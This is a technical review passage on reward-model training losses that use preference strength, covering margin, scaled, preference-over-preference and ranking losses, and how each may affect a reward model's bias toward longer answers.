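### Margins from the reward model's own scores

Most preference datasets don't record how much better the preferred response was. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) tried two ways of supplying this information in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*.

They first had GPT-4 rate preference strength in part of HH-RLHF on a four-level scale like Meta's, then turned the ratings into margins. Accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%.

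Their main method needs no ratings. For each training batch, it calculates the average reward difference, $\mu$, and uses it as the margin for comparisons whose reward difference is below $\mu$. The others keep the ordinary loss. If $\mu$ is 1, a comparison with a reward difference of 0.9 has a gradient weight of 0.52, and one with a difference of 1.1 has a weight of 0.25.

This method also uses a margin, but with the opposite effect to Meta's. It puts more pressure on comparisons the model misranks or barely separates, and leaves the easy ones alone. In the length-only model, the comparisons below average are exactly those the shorter response won, so the length weight would fall slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36 (treating the average as a constant in each update). In real data, the method would also push harder on mislabelled comparisons.

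Qin and colleagues tested it with five language models on six datasets, and accuracy rose in all 30 cases. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on HH-RLHF. For the largest model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama, gains ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 points. On WebGPT, where earlier reward models had learned little besides length, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.3%, which doesn't show whether it relied more or less on length.

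They also used the reward models to select the best of up to 256 responses and had GPT-4 judge the selections. They mention overly verbose answers as a symptom of flawed rewards when introducing the problem, but don't report the length of the selected answers or any other measure of length preference. GPT-4's verdicts can't be used to measure that preference because GPT-4 itself tends to favour detailed answers.

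The more recent *MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) also concentrates on hard comparisons, directing both data augmentation and sampling at those that are ambiguous or that the reward model gets wrong. In the worked example, counting each ambiguous comparison twice would lower the length weight to 0.25, the same result as counting each easy one as half. But augmented data may not have the same effect as repeated data, especially if the new responses differ in length from the originals.

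### Three losses on the same comparisons

The most direct comparison of ways to use preference strength is in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,766 comparisons, with strength $m$ running from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). They compared the ordinary loss with a margin of $m$ inside the sigmoid, and with a scaled loss that multiplies each term by $m$:

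$$-m \log \sigma(\text{reward difference}).$$

The scaled loss gives strong preferences up to three times the influence without assuming that their reward difference should exceed some number.

They ran the comparison twice, once starting from the ordinary language model and once from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on its Chat-Hard section, which pairs good responses with better ones.

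| Loss | From the language model: overall | From the language model: Chat-Hard | From the helpfulness model: overall | From the helpfulness model: Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 80.3% | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.7% | 85.7% |

The scaled loss did best both times, and the margin made little difference overall. On Chat-Hard, the margin lowered accuracy in one case and raised it in the other. None of these results are broken out for comparisons where the better response was shorter.

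In the worked example, both changes would strengthen the length preference. If the easy comparisons have a strength of 3 and the ambiguous ones a strength of 1, the scaled loss raises the length weight to 0.77 and the margin raises it to 1.05. The margin has the larger effect partly because it also applies to weak preferences, whereas the margin in *Llama 2* is zero for the weakest ones.

Wang and colleagues measured output length after using the same three losses in DPO. Answers to a set of test prompts averaged 1,502 characters with the ordinary loss, 1,497 with the margin and 1,515 with scaling. Differences of 1% or less from the ordinary loss are evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a change in the reward models, which the researchers trained separately. The ordinary version also used a KL penalty ten times as strong as the other two. A weaker penalty lets a language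 model move further from its starting point, and all three versions wrote shorter answers than the original model, which averaged 1,729 characters.

The researchers then used their best reward model, which included the scaled loss, for reinforcement learning. Answers averaged 1,843 characters with the PPO algorithm and 2,200 with REINFORCE, so the choice of algorithm affected length even though the reward model was the same. Wang and colleagues take REINFORCE's high score on a benchmark that corrects for length as a sign that the additional text was useful. The main results don't include the same training with a reward model that used the ordinary loss, so we can't tell from them what scaling contributed.

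### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

People who agree about which response is better may still disagree about whether it is "slightly better" or "much better". Chittepu and colleagues therefore replace the scale with another comparison. A rater sees two preferences, for example A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If it is A over B, the current reward difference between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

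$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_{CD}\bigr).$$

The method treats $\Delta_{CD}$ as a constant during each update because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing its ranking of C and D. To keep training stable, the researchers also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

They applied this to DPO, so their experiments have no separate reward model and no length correlation. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score the responses. The researchers used the gaps between those scores to decide which preference was stronger, then discarded the scores. They paired preferences in two ways:

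- **Iterative sampling** compares every preference with two weaker ones, so the model trains on all of them equally often.
- **Random sampling** pairs preferences at random and trains on the stronger of each pair. On average, the strongest preferences appear four times, middling ones twice and the weakest hardly at all.

Random sampling should increase a length preference if the longer response usually wins when the preference is strong. In the worked example, if the easy comparisons are the strongest fifth, the change in frequency alone would raise the length weight from 0.39 to 0.65.

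The paper reports average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column comes from a smaller experiment with 5,000 comparisons, where GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger.

| Training | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 3B, GPT-4.1-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1,800 | 1,869 | 1,455 |
| Margin of 1 for every comparison | 1,823 | 1,864 | 1,476 |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 1,915 | 1,825 | 1,518 |
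| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 1,836 | 1,881 | 1,469 |
| Preference over preference, iterative | 1,919 | 2,004 | – |
| Preference over preference, random | 1,846 | 1,909 | 1,580 |

Margins that grow with preference strength had no consistent effect on length. A margin equal to the score gap made the 3B model's answers 6% longer and the 8B model's 2% shorter. The increase is well above the variation between training runs, but the 8B results have no error estimates, so the decrease may be due to chance. Multiplying the loss by the score gap made answers at most 2% longer.

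Both versions of preference over preference produced longer answers. Iterative sampling gave longer answers than random sampling at both model sizes, even though random sampling concentrates on strong preferences. Iterative sampling also learned more from weak preferences, ranking more of them correctly but fewer of the strong ones. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 80.0%, compared with 71.1% for random sampling. Its longer answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that strong preferences are the main source of length. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that iterative sampling overfits noisy weak preferences, and length could be part of what it overfits, but they don't test this. The two versions may also have moved different distances from the starting model.

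The additional length doesn't explain all of the improvement in quality. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 11.7% with ordinary DPO to 14.2% with random sampling for the 3B model, and from 10.4% to 14.6% for the 8B model.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to prefer larger margins. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

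$$\Pr(\text{misranking}) \le \frac{\hat L}{\ln 2} + 2\Lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt S}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average training loss with margins, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $\Lambda$ and $R$ are limits on the size of the weights and features. $S$ is the sum of $1/m_i^2$ over all comparisons, where $m_i$ is the margin of comparison $i$, and $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ accounts for chance in the sample. Larger margins shrink the middle term, but they raise the training loss unless the model can meet them. Chittepu and colleagues use the bound to explain why random sampling, which includes fewer small margins, does better on new kinds of prompts. However, the theorem assumes that test comparisons resemble the training data, and on such comparisons iterative sampling was more accurate. The bound also holds whether the model meets its margins by detecting quality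 or by rewarding length.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Developers can look for signs of preference strength in data they already have instead of asking for it directly. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried rater agreement, stated strength and decision time. The exact values of any of these may be unreliable, so the method uses them only to sort a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference. It then trains the reward model to put the comparisons' reward differences in the same order, all above zero.

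The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. For a group of two, with reward differences $\Delta_s$ for the stronger preference and $\Delta_w$ for the weaker, it can be rewritten as

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\Delta_s - \ln(1+e^{\Delta_w})\bigr) - \log\sigma(\Delta_w).$$

This is a margin loss on the stronger preference plus the ordinary loss on the weaker one. The margin again depends on the weaker preference's reward difference, but here training can also lower the loss by reducing that difference. At the start of training, when both differences are zero, the stronger preference has a gradient weight of 0.67 and the weaker one 0.17. If the stronger difference is 3, training moves the weaker one toward about 1.5, whether it starts above or below that value.

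Unlike a margin of zero, ResponseRank therefore stops training from pushing weak preferences towards large gaps. The effect on the worked example is small. The length weight rises from 0.39 to 0.43 if each of the 200 easy comparisons forms a group with one ambiguous comparison and the other 600 keep the ordinary loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, training each version 30 times. Ranking by rater agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss and matched the ordinary loss's final score there with about 30% fewer comparisons. That reduction applies only to rater agreement. Ranking by stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because raters also had to write justifications. Ranking comparisons at random, as a control, improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref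 comparisons but not on RewardBench 2, so part of the benefit on MultiPref comes from the loss itself rather than from knowing which preferences are strong.

The main results for language models are all accuracies. They don't include length correlations, output lengths or a separate score for short but better responses. Length is a particular concern here because raters may agree most when they all prefer longer answers. In the earlier example of four raters who respond only to length, the longer response won nearly every unanimous vote. Ranking unanimous comparisons above the others would then train the reward model to give its widest gaps to comparisons decided by length.

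Kaufmann and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could check for this by measuring length correlation on the same responses for models trained with the ordinary loss, with random rankings and with rankings by agreement. The difference between the last two would show how much rater agreement itself changes the preference for length.
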